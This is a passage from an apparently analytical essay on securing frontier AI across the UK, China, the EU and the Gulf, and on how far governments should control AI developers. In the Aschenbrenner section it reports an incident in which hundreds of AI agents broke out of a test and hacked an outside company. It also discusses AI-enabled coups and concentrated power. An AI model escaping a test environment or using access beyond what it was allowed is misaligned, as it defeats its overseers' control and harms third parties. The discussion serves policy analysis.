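The government left the duties to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced fourteen months later. As introduced, the bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems, report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72 hours. The worst breaches could bring a fine of £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers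 could also order an operator to act against a threat to national security.

Any site large enough to train a frontier model would be far above these thresholds. But the bill places its duties on the data centre's operator, and it does not set a security standard for the weights of a developer that rents chips there. The government's separate *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* does address developers, but DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* describes it as voluntary. One of its rules is to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which limits the damage if someone hijacks the model.

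Britain's experience is relevant to the American argument over a seventeenth infrastructure sector. Designation was quick because it imposed no duties on owners, and the government still needed legislation to make them report attacks or meet a minimum standard.

### China's staff, chips and weights

China's limits on travel by AI staff are known from news reports, not published rules. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the Americans would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and their meetings afterwards. *The Information* then reported that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand in their passports.

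If these reports are right, China was using a measure that appears only at the highest levels of RAND's framework for protecting know-how. China may lose ideas as a result, because researchers also learn from foreign colleagues.

The rule on foreign chips also comes from press reports rather than an official announcement. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that new state-funded data centres had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The government has also expressed suspicion of foreign chips publicly. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors.

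A ban would protect state projects from hidden functions in American chips and from a sudden cutoff of American supplies. It would also leave them with less computing power as long as Chinese chips are weaker, which would reduce what China could gain from a stolen model that speeds up research.

China does not appear to have published a binding security standard for model weights. An official but non-binding framework from 2024 lists the theft of a model's parameters among the risks of AI, and general laws on state secrets and technology exports could also cover some models. A binding standard would have fewer secret weights to protect than in the United States, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish many of theirs. It could matter more if these companies already have stronger models that they have not published, or if they start keeping their best models closed.

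### The conditions on chips in the Gulf

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy but depend on the United States for advanced chips, so American officials can set the terms. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it, and American companies would operate the data centres. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones and prevent chips from being diverted.

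In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The earlier training run took 30,000 H100s nearly four months. A GB300 is at least twice as powerful as an H100, so either company could complete the same run in less than two months with its full allocation.

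The department did not publish the detailed conditions, but they may resemble those in its 2024 scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance, which called for physical and cyber security, checks on customers, on-site reviews and assurances from the host government. Conditions like these are aimed at smuggled chips, hostile customers and theft, and would not stop a drone attack.

### Theft, dependence and attack

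Outsiders can infer what a government fears most only from its public measures, and it may also have secret ones. Judging by the public measures, the four cases differ more than their shared talk of security suggests.

| Government | Main fear | Main response | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Dependence on American models | Negotiated access, and rules for companies that sell in Europe | Washington can cut off access |
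| United Kingdom | Attack on, or failure of, essential services | Infrastructure status and the cyber-security bill | No binding standard for weights |
| China | Dependence on American chips, then theft of know-how | Reported chip ban and travel limits | Less computing power |
| Gulf states | Dependence on American chips, and attack since March 2026 | Acceptance of American conditions; the Emirates may disperse its campus | Large sites within Iran's range |

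Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is largely about theft, but Europe owns few of the models it is protecting. An official text from the Council of the EU describes frontier cyber capabilities as "mainly developed outside" the Union. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an EU action plan that consists mostly of recommendations and relies on negotiated access to American models. The American order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June showed how easily European customers could lose that access.

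For Europe, a stolen American model is mainly a danger to the public rather than the loss of a national advantage. In Rhein-Zeitung, Virkkunen gave the example of terrorists obtaining powerful models. This may partly explain why the Code names non-state attackers and leaves state attackers to the developer's judgement. Another likely reason is that national security remains the member states' responsibility, so the Commission has little authority to plan against foreign spies.

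### Building frontier data centres abroad

American companies and officials disagree about whether the most advanced computing should leave the United States. The case for building in the Gulf starts with energy, because power shortages have delayed many American sites. Gulf governments can also pay for construction from their sovereign wealth funds. And if the United States refused to supply them, they could turn to China. RUSI notes that Alibaba and other Chinese companies already have a small but growing presence in the region.

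A small increase in the risk of destruction can outweigh the savings from building a data centre where electricity is cheaper. A campus that uses 700 megawatts on average consumes about 6.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a price three cents lower per kilowatt-hour would save about $184 million a year. If the campus cost $39.3 billion, like New Carlisle, raising its yearly chance of destruction by 0.5 percentage points would cancel that saving.

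Getting power sooner is worth much more. If a year's use of the site is worth a fifth of its cost, opening a year earlier is worth nearly $8 billion, which would offset a 20 per cent chance of losing the whole site. The estimate is rough, but it shows why a company might accept a dangerous location to avoid a long wait for a grid connection.

The risk of theft rises because the host government controls the police, the telephone network and staff visas. It can intercept communications or pressure employees who have families in the country. American operators and strict access rules reduce this risk, but an intelligence service working in its own country has advantages it would not have in the United States.

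A host country could also seize the data centre, though this would not necessarily give it the weights. With confidential computing, the developer could keep the key server in the United States and refuse to unlock the model. The host would still have tens of thousands of chips on which to run something else. The chips would become less useful as parts failed and the manufacturer withheld repairs, but that might take years.

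The third danger is attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may attack data centres to harm their rivals, and Iran's strikes on the Emirates in March 2026 support this warning. American conditions were written to prevent the theft of weights and the seizure of chips, but there is no public evidence that either happened there.

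The strikes also complicate the argument from alliance, because hosting American companies gave the Emirates access to chips but made their data centres more tempting targets. RUSI thinks Iran could have harmed the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest by hitting any foreign company's data centre, but that American ones were more attractive because hitting them could also hurt the US stock market. The two governments also have to settle who protects a foreign-owned site. RUSI asks whether host states should require physical protection, and what the companies would owe in return.

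RUSI thinks the Gulf still has the energy, capital and position between East and West that made it a reason to build there. It also notes that Amazon advised customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict, which a country that kept all its data at home could not do. Ukraine expanded its digital public services under Russian attack, and Estonia keeps copies of government data abroad in a "data embassy". Foreign sites can therefore make a country safer, provided it also has sites at home.

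A frontier developer should decide whether to build in the Emirates based on what it plans to run there. Serving local customers with a model already on sale is defensible if other regions can take over the work, because a thief would gain little and the developer's research could continue elsewhere. Running an unreleased model that speeds up research is much harder to defend, because that model is the most valuable to steal and its training run may be hard to move. After March 2026, the developer should keep that work out of the Gulf, even if it has to wait longer for power at home.

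## State control of AI development: the case for and against

A developer that keeps its best model at home still decides whom to hire, what to publish and when to release models. Some people who accept the four-premise argument think the state should make those decisions. They don't all have the same kind of control in mind, because a government can control a company in many ways without taking it over.

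### Degrees of control

Suppose a developer called Alder employs 1,000 researchers and has just trained a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It has not released the model.

| Arrangement | Who hires | Who sees the research | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Alder | Alder, and any officials it chooses to tell | Alder |
| Supervision | Alder, within any vetting rules | Alder, and inspectors with a legal right to look | Alder, unless the regulator can object |
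| Defence-contract rules | Alder, but the government clears staff for protected work | Cleared staff and the agency, for work under the contract | The agency for its own version, Alder for the rest |
| Part ownership | Alder | Alder, and any directors the government appoints | Alder's board |
| Joint project | The partner companies, from people the government has cleared | Cleared project staff and a joint board | The joint board, with a government veto |
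| Full nationalisation | The government | Anyone the government clears | The government |

The EU's AI Act is a form of supervision. The American order of June 2026 is closer to advice, because a developer can lawfully skip the review.

Defence-contract rules cover only what the government buys. Boeing cannot sell stealth fighters privately, but it can still sell airliners to ordinary customers. Alder could likewise run one version of its model at a classified site and continue its commercial business. The rules would become much stricter if officials treated the unreleased model itself as a weapon.

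Part ownership of a company may give a government no control over it. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and got no seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would give a public fund votes and board seats (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A tiny holding could also give a government a veto. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for such "golden shares", which officials could use when public safety was in danger.

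In a joint project, Alder and its competitors would stay in private hands but pool their best researchers and chips. Under full nationalisation, the government would own the company. A president probably could not order nationalisation alone, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes.

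### The case for strong control

An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service has recruited someone at Alder, but be unable to warn the company without exposing its source. If the government ran Alder's security, it could move that person to other work without giving the reason. This would be hard on an employee who was wrongly suspected, and who might never see the evidence.

Government agencies can do counter-intelligence work that would be illegal for a company. The FBI can tap a suspect's phone with a court's approval, and investigators can check an applicant against secret files. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He cited the recorder at OpenAI as an example of how far people will go, but did not say a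 state had placed it.

The state can catch spies, imprison people who leak classified information, and negotiate limits on AI with other governments. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the need for security might alone justify a government project.

But governments lose secrets too. In 2015 American officials disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Moving Alder's weights to a government building would help only if the agency running it had better security than Alder. The NSA might, but the government as a whole has not shown that it does.

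A government could also make every American developer wait. If Alder finds a warning sign in its model and delays the release by three months on its own, a competitor may take its customers. Existing contracts also make waiting harder. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. If the non-cancellable payments were spread evenly over the decade, Anthropic would owe about $21 billion during a six-month pause, although it could keep selling its existing models. Many employees seem to want a common limit. More than 1,300 people at frontier developers signed a letter in 2026 asking the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

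A government with the power to delay AI development may not want to use it. Trump has rejected calls to slow down, and CoinGape quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". A state project under his administration might well have moved faster than the companies.

Owning shares in AI companies would give a government another reason not to wait. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial incentive to help the companies grow. If it held 5 per cent of a company worth $1.4 trillion, a safety delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost taxpayers $7 billion. With the 50 per cent that Sanders proposes, the government would have enough votes to order a delay, but the same fall in the share price would cost taxpayers $70 billion.

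### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the events of 2026

Aschenbrenner forecast a government AI project for 2027 or 2028. He suggested that developers might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, so the project would not have to involve literal nationalisation.

| What he expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations of AI, such as hacking critical systems | Largely happened |
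| Officials asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AI | Happened, partly before the demonstrations |
| Leading developers merging | No, they still compete |
| A few hundred researchers moving to a secure site | No public sign |
| Congress paying trillions for chips and power | No, private companies pay for most of it |

Only the first two were due by the end of 2026, so he could still be right about the rest. The demonstrations included Mythos and a July incident in which at least 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Burg and Jekielek (2026) report in *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Officials had already been using the nuclear comparison. Gibbons (2026) reports in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a commission that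 advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and that the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

The administration's response has been much milder than Aschenbrenner expected. Trump categorically rejected nationalising the leading developers when *Time* asked him about it, but said the government might take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tgcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. OpenAI had already discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, according to Abdullahi's (2026) *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Such stakes would fit a wider pattern, as the administration has announced 43 deals involving shares or options to buy them, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

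Clayton talks mostly about supervision, in which a regulator checks on companies but doesn't run them. He wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, and has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk, as Hindustan Times reports.

The nearest thing to a public joint project is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for scientific research. iXBT's *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD were putting in more than $1 billion, while the government was expected to add $100 million. Aschenbrenner thought most of the money would come from Congress. The programme also does not take over the development of new models.

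A larger secret project might exist, but it would be hard to hide. Satellites can photograph big data centres, and colleagues would notice if several hundred leading researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs.

### Control by stages

Other analysts expected the government to increase its control gradually. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might control AI developers, calls a new Manhattan Project an "unrealistic and reductive" model for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding. In a later discussion of the essay, its writers distinguished owning frontier AI from controlling it, and said the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

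The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides state control into three stages. The government first demands information through reports and tests. It then sets conditions, such as who may use a model or whether its weights may leave the country. In the third stage, it brings developers into classified work and gets priority use of their systems. The article treats nationalisation as a last resort, to be used if these measures fail or if leaders decide after a crisis that private control is too dangerous.

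The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington further towards state control: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on private models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos is an early example of a dangerous model. The armed forces rely on commercial models, though they showed they could change supplier when they replaced Claude.

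This account fits the events of 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's, but it overstates how one-way the process has been. The Trump administration withdrew the export rule on weights, shortened the planned review from 90 days to 30 and let Anthropic restore public access to Fable 5. The theory is also hard to disprove, because almost any new rule can count as another step towards state control.

China has even less reason to seize a developer. The Cairo Review notes that Beijing can already influence companies through registration rules, state purchasing and access to chips, an approach the Review calls "state steering". It adds that a takeover could drive away the engineers who made a company successful. American officials might learn from China's approach that owning a developer is often unnecessary and could reduce its value.

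### How far the Manhattan Project is a guide

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the US government about $2 billion (roughly $35 billion in today's money). It relied heavily on contractors. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium factory, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The project was closer to a joint effort under military command than to a purely government one.

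**Commercial use.** The atomic bomb had no commercial market, so the army did not have to take a product away from millions of customers. Alder's model might both find software flaws for an intelligence agency and repair a hospital's software. Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear power, jet engines and satellites also had civilian uses, which companies developed after the government had dealt with the military ones. But AI already has millions of customers, who would lose access to the best models if the government reserved them for itself.

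Private investment has made a government takeover of AI companies far more expensive. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in autumn 2026, and Anthropic's planned share offering valued it at nearly $2 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost almost a hundred times as much as the Manhattan Project in today's money. Amazon's New Carlisle campus alone probably cost more than the Manhattan Project did. The government could spend much less on a joint project by paying for secure buildings and leaving the companies with their owners.

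The number of developers also makes state control harder. When the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, it had no American companies building rival bombs. If the government nationalised only Alder, its best researchers could join a competitor. If it took over every American developer, Chinese companies would still publish open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones.

AI research has been public for much longer than nuclear research was. American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, little more than a year after its discovery. AI researchers published the transformer in 2017, and people all over the world have built on it since. A secret project could therefore protect only new methods.

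Military control of the wartime project also failed to protect its most important secret, though it may have delayed the theft. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

Public projects can take other forms. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral prefers the Human Genome Project, in which governments and charities paid scientists to read human DNA and publish the results quickly. This model would suit shared safety tests or medical research, but it would be a bad one for protecting weights, because the project worked by giving its results away. The Manhattan Project is a much better guide to guarding a small research site than to taking control of an industry.

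### Securitisation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a person with authority presents something as a security issue by declaring that something valuable faces a threat to its survival and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. The issue is securitised only if the audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts this claim. The speaker can then use measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy or seizing property.

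The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. Leaders can exaggerate a small danger, or deal with a serious one through ordinary law. It therefore helps to ask separately whether there is good evidence of a danger that a measure would reduce, and whether the measure sets aside normal rules.

Section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to set security terms for its AI suppliers, addresses a real danger in an ordinary way. Congress debated the law, and a company that dislikes the terms can stop selling to the Pentagon. The letter that made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026 may also have addressed a real danger, but its speed and lack of detail made it much more unusual.

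A week later, Trump told Axios (2026) that he had come to see Anthropic as a national security threat, but that relations had since improved. Axios adds that the company had faced treatment usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The models had not become less capable in a week, so the quarrel with the company probably affected how officials described the threat. The flaw reported by Amazon may still have been important.

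The Cairo Review argues that AI companies' leaders strengthen the case for state control over model releases and chips when they compare AI to nuclear weapons. It quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who rejects the comparison because he recommends his chips to his family and "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". Huang has a commercial interest in fewer chip controls, but he is right that the comparison leaves out most of the chips' uses.

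Exceptional measures can outlast the danger that justified them. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project went on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for that reason. An order that restricts an AI model should therefore expire on a fixed date unless officials show that the danger remains. The developer should also be able to challenge the order in court, if necessary before a judge who can see classified evidence.

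### An arms race

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is also a reason not to race, because it gives rivals a motive for sabotage. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on that same motive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned in 2025 that an American Manhattan Project for AI could make China speed up its own work.

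Less dramatic forms of control may have a similar effect. A Cairo Review article says Chinese analysts see the Anthropic dispute, and the company's engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will put military needs above a developer's values. American analysts often assume that Chinese developers are effectively state projects, although the article finds no evidence that these developers are deeply involved in China's military industry. Each government could then tighten its control in response to the other.

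The main reply is that the competition exists anyway. American and Chinese companies are already trying to build better models, and a government that left Alder unprotected would make it easier to steal from. A state that controlled its developers could also promise another state that they would stop, a promise no company can make for its competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, thinks slowing American companies would slow China too, because much of China's progress comes from following American work.

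This reply works well for defensive measures, because two-person control and background checks do not make Alder's model more threatening to China. It works badly for a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, because a rival could not tell whether its leaders planned to share the results or use them as a weapon.

### Secrecy and outside research

A secret project would let fewer people look for its mistakes. Suppose each researcher who examines a safety method has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw. If 30 cleared researchers examine it independently, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one will notice the flaw, while a group of 300 would almost certainly find it.

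The public could also lose track of what the government was doing. Truman learned the full story of the Manhattan Project only after he became president. The secrecy around the review of covered frontier models is a milder example.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes openness much further. It describes a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This would help outside researchers and make a secret takeover harder. But publishing every training method would also help states that broke the delay, so the plan depends on reliable inspections.

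A defender of strong control can reply that protecting weights does not require secrecy about safety. Alder could publish its test results and methods for detecting deception, but keep its training methods private. Outside researchers could query the model on Alder's own machines without being able to copy it. Aschenbrenner himself suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials. These arrangements would answer much of the objection, as long as the officials who run the project cannot decide alone what counts as secret.

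### Foreign staff

Limits on foreign staff could remove many of a developer's best people. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of these researchers, 38 per cent of those working in the United States had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree does not establish citizenship, and many of these researchers have since become Americans, but the figures show how much the country relies on people who grew up elsewhere.

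The Manhattan Project also relied on foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Excluding such scientists can backfire. In 1950 the US government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, on suspicion of communist links. It kept him in the country for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

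These limits respond to a real security concern. A foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives or appeal to the employee's loyalty, and an American security service may know little about a foreign employee's earlier life. But nationality is a poor substitute for good vetting. Hall, who spied at Los Alamos, was born in New York, and the Booz Allen employees who took NSA secrets were American citizens with clearances.

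The number of people affected depends on how widely the rule applies. If 40 per cent of Alder's 1,000 researchers were foreign citizens, a ban across the company would remove 400 of them. If the rule covered only the 30 people who could reach the weights directly, it would affect about 12, who could move to other research. The June letter covered all of Anthropic's foreign employees. The narrower rule would provide most of the protection for weights with much less disruption, but it would do less to protect training methods, which many more people have to know.

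### Concentrated power

Kokotajlo told Burg and Jekielek that whoever controlled an army of superintelligences "would be able to control the country, one way or another". That person might be a president or a company's chief executive. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs".

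People who fear companies more than the state tend to favour public ownership. Two arguments for it from 2026 do not rely mainly on the threat of foreign spies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Schneier and Sanders argued that both developers began by promising to serve humanity but ended up protecting their investors' interests. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman wants the left to take over a dangerous industry that is becoming part of the security state.

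Lichtenberg quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave the United States with Chinese-style social control. Adam Thierer makes a broader case against central management in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says people demand political control of every powerful new technology, usually in the name of safety, jobs or security.

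Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse. He argues that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, while a president has to deal with courts, Congress and generals who may refuse an illegal order. He adds that these checks have lasted for more than two centuries, whereas the arrangements AI companies invented to govern themselves failed the first time they were tested.

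This is a good argument against leaving the matter to a chief executive, but the technology he describes may remove one of his checks. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people, so fewer would be in a position to refuse to take part.

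The three researchers recommend that no single person control the most capable systems, and that independent experts check these systems for hidden loyalties. They also want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. This protection would require the government to accept some refusals, but the Pentagon objected to Anthropic partly because Anthropic's model might refuse a military order.

Gibbons compares AI with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Similarly, either Alder or an independent regulator could be able to stop the release of a model. Supervising several private developers preserves this division of authority. A joint project would weaken it, and nationalisation would remove it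 unless Congress made the regulator truly independent of the agency that owned the model.
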